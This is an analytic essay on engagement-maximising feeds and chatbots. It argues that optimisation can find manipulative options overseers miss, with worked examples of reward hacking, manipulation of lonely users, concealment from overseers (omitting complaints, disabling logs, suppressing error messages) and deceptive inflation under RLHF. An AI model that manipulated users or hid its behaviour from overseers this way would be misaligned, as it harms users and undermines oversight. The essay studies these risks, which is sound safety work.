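# Engagement-Maximising AI and Manipulative Options Its Overseers Cannot See

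## How engagement becomes a training signal, and what the overseer sees of it

An engagement-maximising AI system is one that its makers reward for holding people's attention. Familiar examples include the ranked feeds of social networks and video sites, which pick what each person sees next. Some companies now train chatbots on similar signals. The makers measure attention as engagement, meaning recorded use of the product, such as clicks, minutes spent, return visits and thumbs-up ratings. An automated search then finds whatever raises these measures. Critics worry that the search may find ways of influencing people that the makers never thought of and would not recognise as manipulative. How much harm feeds have done is still in dispute. Vendrov and Nixon argued early on that feeds optimise for numbers only weakly tied to what users care about, but they later conceded that the evidence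 of concrete harm was weak.

### The parts of the system

A chatbot that also recommends content might show a short list of suggested questions, and perhaps a few videos, when someone opens it, then reply once the person types something. ByteDance, the company that launched TikTok, runs a chatbot of roughly this kind. *Bridging Passive and Active*, by its engineers Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), calls the suggested questions "conversation starters".

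The chatbot's policy is the rule that turns a situation (this user's history, the words typed so far) into an action (these five starters, this reply). The reward is a number that scores the action. An optimiser is a process that searches possible actions or policies for those that score highest on a given measure. Here the optimiser is mostly the training procedure, which adjusts the policy's internal settings to make high-scoring actions more likely. The chatbot doesn't need to understand people or intend anything towards them for this to happen.

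The user's behaviour in the product supplies the engagement signal. The overseer is the person or team that sets the reward, checks the system's behaviour and can correct it. In a large company, several teams share this role, and they do not all look at the same things.

Engagement is a proxy, a measure used in place of what one cares about because it is easier to record. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why platforms use it. A company may want advertising revenue, happy users or civic benefits, but these goals can't guide an algorithm's choice of which post to show someone next, because nobody can trace such distant results back to a single choice. A click is recorded within seconds and is tied to a specific post. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them,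 which led to widespread clickbait thumbnails, so the company switched to expected watch time.

Engagement also differs from the preferences people state when asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults on social media, compared feeds that participants curated for themselves with a feed ranked for engagement. Participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they curated resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly generated feeds did. Stated preferences may not be the real ones, since people may describe themselves flatteringly, but a system that receives only click data has no access to them.

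### The loop in a ranked feed

A feed's recommender system chooses from far more material than anyone could look at. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Its system scores candidate videos for each person and sends the 10 to 20 highest-ranked to their phone.

X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, describes the scoring step in the notes to its published feed code. A neural network reads the user's past engagement and predicts the probability of fifteen possible actions on each post, among them a like, a reply, a click, a pause to read, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum:

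score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a report scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10. A post with a 4% chance of a like, 4% of a reply and 0.1% of a report scores 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.19, so it ranks higher. The formula gives a grateful reply and a furious one the same weight. X also reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so an overseer who wants to know what sort of post the feed favours has no list of rules to read.

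The user then scrolls, taps or leaves, and the company logs the action. Platforms rely on such implicit signals because they are plentiful. Narayanan notes that YouTube's researchers chose to train on completed watches rather than thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed watches. Training on the log changes the network's predictions, which changes the next ranking.

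Clicks partly reflect the system's own earlier choices, because people can click only on what it has shown them. Wu and colleagues found that the most popular 1% of conversation starters accounted for 70% of all displays. To counter this, they also trained on questions that users had typed unprompted.

The company uses an A/B test to decide whether to ship a change of this kind. It gives the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, then compares the groups. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. With enough users, the test can detect tiny effects. The ByteDance team's new version raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.04%, or four extra days in every ten thousand, which the team calls highly significant for a mature product.

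The test measures a difference between two averages. It doesn't show how the change produced that difference, and it covers only the period in which it ran. Narayanan gives an example from Facebook, where more notifications raised engagement in the short term and lowered it over a year. The company learned this only because it ran that test for an unusually long time. Most changes never get such a long test, because a platform makes countless other changes in the meantime. The method also cannot detect harms to society at large, since they affect both groups.

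### The loop in a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and usually apply reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as giving the model a prompt, having it write several responses, rating them, and updating the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

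In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the ratings trace back to people. Human annotators cannot score the millions of replies that training produces, so developers first build a reward model, a second network that imitates the annotators' judgement. Annotators see two replies to the same conversation and choose the better one. The reward model assigns each reply a score r, and training fits the scores so that

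probability that annotators prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 2-point lead means a chance of about 88%. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Annotators in standard RLHF follow the overseer's written guidelines, so the overseer has at least a rough idea of what earns reward. That changes when the signal comes from users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's assistant partly on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They built a model to predict the reaction and added its output to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the heaviest weight on Love received 28% more hearts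 than the baseline, or about 280 extra per million replies. It also wrote more cheerfully and said goodbye when users weren't leaving, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so training on hearts had reinforced saying goodbye.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second Meta team ran the whole cycle fifteen times on its social chat characters. In each round, the team logs real conversations, filters and samples them, and has annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. It trains reward models on the rankings, and smaller models on user signals such as whether the person writes again within ten minutes. It then updates the chatbot, tests it offline, and runs a seven-day A/B test with about a tenth of traffic in each group. The team judges the result mainly by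 two metrics. Engagement breadth is the average share of measurement periods in which a user was active, and engagement depth is the average amount of use among active users.

Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both depth and breadth. For the exception, version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, against a usual 50 to 65%, yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The optimiser had found replies that raised the reward model's score without making users more engaged. The team has since treated win rates above 65% as a warning.

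The team noticed that failure because engagement fell. The reward model was a proxy for engagement, which the team could measure directly. But when engagement is itself used as a proxy for the user's good, the A/B test has no measure of that good to check it against, so a version that increased use in a way that was bad for users would have counted as a success.

### What reaches the overseer

| Step | In the overseer's view | Out of view |
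|---|---|---|
| The system acts | Code, reward weights, a sample of rankings and replies | Nearly every individual ranking and reply |
| The user responds | Clicks, minutes, ratings, return visits | Reasons for the click; what the user now believes |
| The company logs the response | Dashboards of totals and averages | Whatever happens away from the product |
| The optimiser updates the policy | Reward scores, offline test scores | Which pattern in the data the update has strengthened |
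| An A/B test compares versions | A difference in engagement over days or weeks | How it came about; slower or wider effects |
| The new version reaches everyone | Complaints, press reports, the same dashboards | Users who see nothing to complain about |

The volume of conversations accounts for much of the right-hand column. The Information put ChatGPT's weekly users at 910 million early in 2026. If each had one conversation a week and a reviewer could read one a minute, reading them all would take about 380,000 people working full time. Companies can run automated classifiers over far more text than that, but people have to specify what a classifier should detect. Meta's chat team tracks reply length, emoji, preachy tone, needless refusals and similar features, all of which describe the text of a reply rather than the person who read it. The team also filters conversations for privacy and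 safety before annotators see them. This is proper, but it may remove some of the conversations that someone looking for harm would most want to read.

Testing before release has a similar slant. OpenAI lists offline evaluations, sessions in which its experts talk to the model, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. In May 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, although the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. To judge the model's influence on ordinary, well-meaning users, OpenAI relied largely on the experts' impressions and the A/B metrics. After withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model, it wrote that the A/B tests had lacked the right signals. Han and colleagues found their chatbot's superfluous goodbyes partly by reading its output, a method that they say does not scale and misses finer changes. Those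 goodbyes were also unusually easy to measure, because a text search can count the word "bye" once somebody has noticed it.

Even a complete log doesn't show why a user clicked. On an academic feed on the social network Bluesky, *Paper Skygest* (2026) found that the rate of likes and reposts depended strongly on how high a post stood in the list. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out that watch time reflects the length of a video as well as interest in it. Engineers have methods for correcting these two distortions because position and length are in the data, but the data generally don't include motives such as loneliness or a wish to end an argument with oneself.

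### Who fails to notice

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it. An unseen option is an action available to the system that the overseer has not thought of or would not recognise as manipulative. An option can be unseen in this sense even if the user notices the manipulation.

Sometimes the overseer knows about an influence that the user does not notice. Someone who likes the top post in a feed may not realise that its position affected their choice, even though the engineers have measured the effect. The influence may still be objectionable, but the overseer can decide what to do about it.

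Users can also notice something the overseer has missed. Some years ago, Netflix subscribers complained that film thumbnails seemed to depend on the viewer's race. Black viewers, for instance, saw a thumbnail with two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it did not ask for anyone's race. Narayanan explains that the subscribers and the company could both be right, because a system that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something close to race without anyone intending it.

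People do not complain about an influence they are unaware of, and may even be grateful for it, so complaints will not reveal it to overseers. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's leaders began getting puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. On a dashboard, users like these appear as satisfied customers who come back often.

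The practical task is to judge whether a system is using options its overseer cannot see. Suppose an update to the chatbot raises active days by 0.04%. The cause could be better answers or a turn of phrase that makes lonely people reluctant to log off. To tell which, someone has to find out what changed in the replies and conversation starters, how the change affected the people who read them, and whether the overseer would have called it manipulation if someone had pointed it out.

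## The argument from options the overseer cannot see

People suspected that AI systems would find unseen options long before anyone ran a chatbot on user feedback. Their suspicion rests on a short argument. For an engagement-maximising system it goes like this:

1. Some manipulative actions raise engagement.
2. A capable search covers more options than the overseer can list.
3. The overseer removes only the manipulative options that it recognises.
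4. So the manipulative options that remain are ones the overseer does not recognise, and a stronger search is likelier to reach one.

The first half of the conclusion is nearly a tautology. If the overseer removes everything it recognises, whatever is left is unrecognised, but it doesn't follow that anything is left. The second half is a stronger claim, because it requires some manipulative options to survive the removal and score well enough for the search to pick them.

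### The user inside the objective

The early texts were mostly about machines much more powerful than a video feed. In *User manipulation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if an AI's goal involves its users at any step, the AI has by default a reason to influence the users as well as do the task. For example, an assistant that aims to carry out people's instructions does better if it gets people to give it easier ones. In *User maximization* (2016), he warned that designers who include the user's response in the quantity to be maximised have told the AI to optimise the user.

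The assistant's user supplies only part of its score, whereas an engagement score consists entirely of the user's behaviour, and a feed can't raise watch time without changing what somebody watches. That isn't necessarily manipulation, since a good documentary raises watch time too. Yudkowsky's point establishes that there is pressure on the user, but the argument also requires cases where bypassing someone's judgement scores higher than informing it.

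Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) gives a reason to expect such pressure to have results fairly early in AI's development. Engagement and persuasion suit machine learning because each attempt is short and feedback is plentiful. Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid testers. ChatGPT would collect that many through ordinary use in about five and a half hours if each user had one conversation a week. Persuasive systems can also arise without anyone intending to build them. Barnes expected training on naive customer feedback to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing beliefs.

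Barnes thought that the impact of persuasion on social media was probably exaggerated and that evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate in a short encounter. She put the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the more usual scenarios in which AI escapes human control. Her main reservation was that a companion chatbot might get as much of someone's week as a friend does, and friends and partners probably shape people's views much more than advertisements do.

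### More options than anyone can list

Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles on AI alignment, has a semi-formal version of the claim about search. In Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, U is the measure that the AI maximises and V is what the programmer cares about. The programmer thinks through a set of policies, finds that policy π₁ has the highest expected U, sees that π₁ is also good by the standard of V, and builds a system to maximise U. The system searches a larger set, which contains a policy π₀ that the programmer never considered:

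E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], while E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁]

The programmer may have ranked every policy on the shorter list correctly, but was wrong to assume that the best policy on that list was the best available.

The entry's example is a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed rewarding an AI for improvements in how well it could compress its sensory data, and expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested an easier way to earn this reward. The AI could have a device encrypt a monotonous string of ones and zeros, which would look like noise, and then reveal the key. The noise would then compress to almost nothing, and the AI could repeat the trick for ever. The superfluous goodbyes of Meta's chatbot are a small, harmless case of the same problem. The engineers wanted replies that people would love, and presumably none of them had thought of saying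 goodbye more often as a way to get them.

People may also be bad at making such lists. Arbital suggests that when people think of ways to reach a goal, they look for ways they would approve of, so strange or worthless ones don't come to mind.

One item in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, reads in part: "A powerful AI searches parts of the option space we don't." The item concerns an AI that is smarter than people in whatever field they use it. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an Arbital entry by Yudkowsky (2015), also covers a weaker case. Its standard example is a novice facing a strong chess program, who can't imagine everything the program might do on the board. But the entry adds that a system can be unpredictable while being less competent than a person overall, if it searches where people have difficulty looking. This weaker case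 fits a feed, because a ranking network can't hold a conversation but has compared more sequences of videos than any human editor ever will.

An overseer can also fail to recognise an option after seeing it. *Strong uncontainability*, another article in the same group, imagines showing the blueprint of an air conditioner to someone from the tenth century. They would not expect it to cool a house, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature. In its list, MIRI applies this to the human mind, which people understand poorly, and concludes that people could watch a superintelligence's strategy work on them without understanding why it works.

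*Strong uncontainability* itself contains a reply to this. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. So the strength of the claim depends on how well the rules of a field are known. For influence on people, it depends on how much psychologists, advertisers and confidence tricksters have not yet discovered.

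### What removal leaves behind

A few works discuss the claim about removal. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and later still to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each penalty stops the behaviour it describes, but the AI then chooses the closest variant the penalty doesn't cover.

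According to the entry, this happens only when three conditions hold. The search must still favour whatever made the banned option attractive, the range of options must be too wide for anyone to describe every close substitute for the banned one, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a player who may not use the centre square has no other square that works almost like it. Conversation meets it, because a chatbot forbidden to beg people to stay still has countless other ways to make leaving feel awkward.

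In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted that it mattered. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich space, regardless of what their designers intended.

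Commercial feeds look much like the design that Christiano dismissed. X's published formula adds up predicted engagement and subtracts for blocks, mutes and reports. These penalties cover more than a list of forbidden content would, because they apply to anything users object to, including things no engineer thought of. But they depend on the user noticing, so the formula doesn't penalise a post that influences people without bothering them.

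An overseer can also go beyond a list by training a classifier on examples and hoping that it generalises. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could learn from enough sample restrictions to infer quite different ones, such as a rule against imprisoning small children, or whether it might instead learn to manipulate the people giving the examples. The better the classifier generalises, the more options the overseer can be said to recognise, and the fewer survive, but those that survive are the ones the classifier misses. MIRI's list makes this point about detectors that read an AI's thoughts, saying that training against one produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect.

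Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), explains why manipulative options that overseers miss may be rewarded more than honest behaviour. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human ratings. The raters make systematic mistakes, so in some situations a misleading answer gets a higher rating than a truthful one, and training favours it. If the company hires more thoughtful raters, training favours answers that mislead those raters instead. Cotra still expected ordinary safety training to remove most harms that people can see and test for, including the promotion of addictive behaviour.

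That may be optimistic for an engagement product. Cotra's company wants to stamp out addictive use, and has no stake in minutes spent. A company that rewards its model for return visits has to separate compulsive visits from enthusiastic ones. The person who makes the mistake is different as well. Cotra's raters work for the overseer, so the model gains by fooling the overseer's side. In an engagement product the user supplies the reward, and the system can exploit a user's error without deceiving the overseer about anything. (Whether it would also gain by keeping the overseer ignorant is a separate matter.)

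### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a search draws candidate plans at random, scores each for engagement and carries out the top one. Suppose 5% of all plans are manipulative, and these score higher than every honest plan. The overseer recognises nine in ten of the manipulative plans and removes them. The unrecognised ones make up 0.5% of all plans and still score higher than every honest plan.

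The chance that a given draw is not one of these is 0.995. If the draws are independent, the chance that none of N draws is one of them is 0.995 multiplied by itself N times, so

probability of meeting at least one = 1 − 0.995^N

For 100 plans this is 1 − 0.606, or 39%. For 1,000 plans it is 1 − 0.007, or 99.3%. Since these plans outscore the rest, the AI carries one out whenever its search finds one. Replacing 0.995 with 0.95 gives the result with no removal.

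| Plans searched | Manipulative plan wins if the overseer removes nothing | Manipulative plan wins if the overseer removes what it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Removing the plans that the overseer recognises as manipulative helps a lot when the AI searches 10 or 100 plans, but hardly at all when it searches 1,000. Catching nine-tenths of the manipulative plans only offsets a tenfold increase in search. The winning plans look no worse to the overseer as the risk rises. An overseer who inspects the winning plan from a search of 1,000 will never recognise it as manipulative, though it almost always is.

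This result depends on the assumption that the manipulative plans outscore all the others. If they scored like any other plans, the 0.5% figure would mean that an unrecognised manipulative plan won about once in 200 searches, however many plans each search covered. Choosing the most engaging option works against the user only if manipulation is over-represented among the top scores. In an intermediate case, where one in ten of the unrecognised plans beats the honest ones and the other nine never win, a search of 1,000 plans ends in manipulation 39% of the time instead of 99.3%.

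The calculation also depends on the plans being independent. A thousand replies by one model to one question tend to be variations on a few ideas, and if they amount to only 100 different plans, the chance of meeting an unrecognised manipulative plan is again 39%. The share of such plans is also a guess. If it were one in a million, the chance of meeting one would be 0.1% in a search of 1,000 plans and 63% in a search of a million. Designers can also weaken the selection, for instance by choosing at random among the better plans instead of always taking the best (quantilisation).

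### Search without a planner

A serious objection to this argument is that an intelligent agent needn't search all possible plans for the one its evaluator would rate highest. A real chatbot doesn't draw up a thousand plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted engagement. Much of the older literature pictured an AI that does search this way. Such an AI would seek out the evaluator's blind spots, because that is where undeserved high ratings are.

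Someone choosing a holiday thinks of three or four places, uses their judgement to compare them, and books one. They don't look for the brochure that would most completely overwhelm that judgement, and if they suspected they were holding it, they would probably put it down. An AI that cared about its users' welfare could likewise use its estimates of their welfare as a tool for choosing well. It would sometimes make mistakes, but it would have no reason to search for plans that made the estimates too high.

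Training on a reward does not necessarily create an agent that wants the reward. It strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward. A chatbot trained on users' heart reactions might just become warm and chatty, without wanting the reactions.

All of this seems right about agents, and it undermines any claim that a capable chatbot trained on engagement is bound to scheme for engagement. It weakens the argument about unseen options less, because that argument needs a search but doesn't need the chatbot to do it. In the products described so far, the training procedure and the A/B tests do the searching. Meta's chatbot didn't have to want hearts to start saying goodbye too often. A phrase that made lonely people reluctant to log off could spread through a model's replies in the same way. A ranked feed is even closer to the example, since it actually picks the top scorers from a list.

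However, this kind of selection can find fewer options than a planner could. Training can strengthen only behaviours the model already sometimes produces, so N in the example is the number of substantially different behaviours in the sampled replies. The A/B tests add little to N. The Meta team behind the social chat characters completed fifteen cycles, so it compared very few finished versions. The search within each cycle was much larger, but it ran mostly against reward models, and some of the optimisation pressure went into fooling those models instead of people, as with version 12.

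A planner could also find strategies that selection would miss. A strategy might need a dozen separate steps over a month and raise engagement only at the last one. Sampled replies would almost never contain the whole sequence by chance, so training would have nothing to reinforce. An agent that understood people and wanted their attention could plan the sequence in advance. The objection is therefore about which unseen options a given system is likely to find, and it suggests that today's feeds will tend to find simple ones that raise engagement quickly.

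### Where evidence has to come in

A search can clearly cover more options than an overseer can list, since there are more possible hundred-word replies than anyone could write down. It is less clear that the unlisted options include new kinds of influence. A million rewordings of the same flattery would count as a million options, but an overseer who knows about flattery might recognise nearly all of them.

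The claim that an overseer removes only what it recognises is about a particular company, and someone with access can check it. It would be false of a company whose staff approved every conversation starter in advance and let the chatbot show no others. Arbital similarly recommends confining advanced AI to approved kinds of strategy instead of forbidding bad ones. An approved list is practical for five suggested questions, but restricting free conversation to one would remove most of what people use a chatbot for. Staff could also misjudge a question's effect on people and approve it.

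The argument also depends on a claim about people. Some forms of influence must hold attention better than honest alternatives do, and an informed overseer must be unable to recognise them as manipulative. Reasoning about search can't show that such forms of influence exist. If confidence tricksters and advertisers have already found nearly all the weaknesses people have, a stronger search will mostly rediscover their methods, and an overseer who has studied those methods will recognise them.

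## When the overseer's ignorance is worth something to the system

So far, the overseer's ignorance has mattered only because overseers cannot remove manipulative options they cannot see. But a system may also earn more reward the less its overseer knows. Training can then favour behaviour that keeps the overseer ignorant, even if the system has no representation of an overseer.

Take an example with invented numbers. A chatbot can handle a conversation in two ways. If it answers honestly, the user stays for 10 minutes and the conversation is worth 10 to them, on a scale where one point is one well-spent minute. If it plays on the user's loneliness, the user stays for 14 minutes but the conversation is worth only 4. The reward is the number of minutes, less 20 whenever the overseer notices manipulation. Let q be the probability that the overseer notices. Then

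expected reward of manipulation = 14 − 20q

Honesty yields 10, so manipulation yields more only when q is below 0.2. At q = 0.3, manipulation yields 8. Now suppose the system can lower q from 0.3 to 0.1 through some form of concealment that reduces engagement by one minute. Manipulation then yields 14 − 1 − 2 = 11, which is more than honesty yields.

| Option | Minutes | Chance that the overseer notices | Expected reward | Worth to the user |
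|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Manipulation | 14 | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Manipulation with concealment | 13 | 0.1 | 11 | 4 |

The threshold of 0.2 is the extra engagement divided by the penalty, 4 ÷ 20. If the penalty were 5, the overseer would have to notice manipulation more than 80% of the time for honesty to score higher. If it were below 4, manipulation would score higher even if the overseer always noticed it. With no penalty, manipulation scores 14 whether or not anyone notices, so the overseer's ignorance is worth nothing to the system. Such a system may treat its users worse, but training gives it no reason to hide what it does.

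Small changes in q can also be worth nothing to the system. Lowering q from 0.3 to 0.25 raises the reward for manipulation to 9, which is still less than the reward for honesty. The overseer in this example needs to keep q safely above 0.2, but doesn't need to catch everything.

In a real product, the penalty may come from annotators who mark a reply down, a classifier that subtracts points, or staff who withdraw a whole version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. A withdrawal comes too late to lower any score the model received in training, but it affects which version the company builds on next. Manipulation that nobody notices is therefore somewhat more likely to carry over to later versions.

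### Exploiting, preserving and producing ignorance

A system exploits ignorance when it uses an option that the overseer already fails to recognise. The value of q affects which option earns most, but the system's behaviour does not change q. A feed that has drifted towards posts that make people anxious is exploiting ignorance if nobody at the company has thought to look for anxiety.

A system preserves ignorance when its behaviour stops the overseer from learning something they were about to learn. For example, staff might ask a chatbot to summarise the week's complaints, and it leaves out the ones about its own manner. A system produces ignorance when it leaves the overseer knowing less than before, for example by switching off a log they used to read.

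Preserving the overseer's ignorance is worth as much to the system as producing it. Keeping q at 0.1 when it would have risen to 0.3 has the same value as lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1. The two differ in practice for the overseer, because someone may notice when a log stops receiving entries, whereas a complaint that never arrives leaves the dashboards unchanged.

A two-part test helps separate exploiting ignorance from the other two. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. Here, the event is the overseer's failure to notice something. A system that can only exploit ignorance meets the second condition, because it gains when the overseer misses something, but not the first, because it can't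 bring that about.

Diagrams of cause and effect make the first condition easier to check. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a system that recommends posts to earn clicks. Arrows run from the posts to the user's opinions and from those opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. For the overseer, the corresponding path runs from the system's actions to what the overseer learns, and from there to the penalty. If that path doesn't exist, for example because the penalty depends only on evidence the system can't affect, the system has no incentive to produce or preserve ignorance. Exploitation would still be possible. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

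The two diagrams also show the user and the overseer separately. In an engagement product, influencing the user raises the reward directly, while influencing what the overseer learns only prevents a deduction from the reward.

It can be hard to tell from the reward alone whether training has produced manipulation with concealment or manipulation that is merely subtle. Suppose that a different appeal to loneliness holds people for 13 minutes, and the overseer notices it only a tenth of the time because it is subtle. Its expected reward is 13 − 2 = 11, the same as for manipulation with concealment. Training that penalises what the overseer notices will therefore favour inconspicuous manipulation, even if the system does nothing to hide it.

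This result may be more likely for systems without a planner. In the example, manipulation without concealment earns 8 and concealment without manipulation earns 9, both less than honesty. A training process that reinforces one small change at a time would therefore tend to stay with honesty unless manipulation and concealment happened to appear in the same sampled reply. An option that is inconspicuous from the start doesn't require the two to appear together.

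Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, made a related distinction between gaming a fixed evaluation and spending resources to degrade it. They conjectured that degrading it becomes worthwhile above some level of capability, because a weak system gains more from working on the task, while a strong one has already collected most of those gains. They gave a partial argument, which they said was not a proof. The running example also has a threshold. Manipulation earns 12 minutes at q = 0.1 before subtracting anything for concealment, so concealment is worthwhile if it reduces that by less than 2 minutes. A system that becomes skilled enough to shrink the reduction from 3 minutes to 1 crosses the threshold, although neither its reward nor its overseer has changed.

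Wang and Huang also assumed that the overseer's ignorance can grow through a slower process that requires no strategy from the system. As systems become more capable, their output becomes longer and more intricate, so an evaluator with the same amount of time takes in a smaller share of it.

### What training maximises when the evaluator sees only part

The example assumes a value for q. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator whose mistakes follow from what they see and what they believe. The evaluator is whoever gives the feedback that training turns into reward. In standard RLHF this is an annotator working for the overseer, and in a product trained on thumbs-up ratings it is the user.

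The model works as follows:

1. The system acts and a sequence of events s takes place. Its true return G(s) is how good the sequence is by the evaluator's own standards.
2. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s). Several different sequences may produce the same observation, a condition called partial observability.
3. From the observation, the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have taken place.
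4. The evaluator judges the result by its average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

5. When comparing two results, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher average. The probability follows the same S-shaped formula as in ordinary reward modelling.
6. The training process fits a reward to these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. It therefore learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best.

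A policy π can lead to many sequences. Its true return, J(π), is the average of G over them, and its observed return, J_obs(π), is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues proved that the optimal policies under RLHF are those with the highest observed return. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations (the same events always look the same to the evaluator).

The main example is an assistant that installs two pieces of software on someone's computer. The person judges its work from a log. The first piece, a driver, is worth 1. The second is worth 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. The assistant can let the computer report a failure or suppress the error message. Suppressing it subtracts a further r points because people dislike hidden failures. If r = 5, the total return is 1 − 5 = −4 for a visible failure and 1 − 5 − 5 = −9 for a hidden one.

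If the log mentions only the driver, the person can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or stopped after the driver, which would have been worth 1. Suppose they give the hidden failure a probability p. Their estimate is

−9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 10p

At p = 0.2 the estimate is −1. The hidden failure looks 3 points better than a visible one, though it is really 5 points worse, so training favours hiding. At p = 0.6 the estimate is −5 and training no longer favours hiding. The general threshold is p = 5 ÷ (5 + r), which is one half here. Suspicion plays the role that q played in the chatbot example. The more people dislike hidden failures, the less suspicious they need to be for training to stop favouring hiding.

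### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues defined a sequence's overestimation error as the amount by which it looks better to the evaluator than it is, and its underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse. If the evaluator overestimates a sequence, its underestimation error is zero, and vice versa. They then compared two policies by their average errors of each kind.

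A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher observed return. The suppressed error message is an example. The definition requires a false belief to regularly accompany the better score, but it doesn't require intent.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. It keeps the evaluator better informed, but the extra information isn't worth the lost return. The paper compares it to a PhD student who could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes of a weekly one-hour meeting. If the student spends the full hour on it, the supervisor learns more about that work but has no time left to discuss what to do next.

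Suspicion can cause this kind of waste. Suppose that the second installation has only a 20% chance of success. Trying it with normal logging gives an average return of 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so the assistant should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But a person with p = 0.6 thinks that stopping probably hides a failure, and values it at −5. Training then favours trying the installation. The extra suspicion prevents the deception but lowers the person's average return by 2 points. Greater suspicion alone is therefore not a reliable remedy for an overseer who can't see what happened.

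Theorem 4.5 applies when observations are deterministic and training has found a policy with the highest possible observed return. If this policy is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy whose observed return is lower.

The proof rests on one identity. For any policy,

average overestimation error − average underestimation error = J_obs − J

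The policy that training selects has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so the right-hand side is larger for the selected policy. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which means the selected policy has a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. Higher overestimation error together with the higher observed return is deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation error together with the lower true return is overjustification.

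In the chatbot example, manipulation with concealment goes unnoticed nine times in ten. It then scores 13 and is worth 4, an overestimate of 9. In the tenth case it scores 13 − 20 = −7, an underestimate of 11. The averages are 8.1 and 1.1, and the difference is 7, which matches the observed return of 11 minus the true return of 4. Honesty has no error of either kind. The manipulative policy therefore shows deceptive inflation, but not overjustification, since its underestimation error is higher than honesty's. (Noticing is a matter of chance here, whereas the theorem assumes deterministic observations. Lang and colleagues need that assumption to show that RLHF maximises observed return, which the chatbot example takes for granted.)

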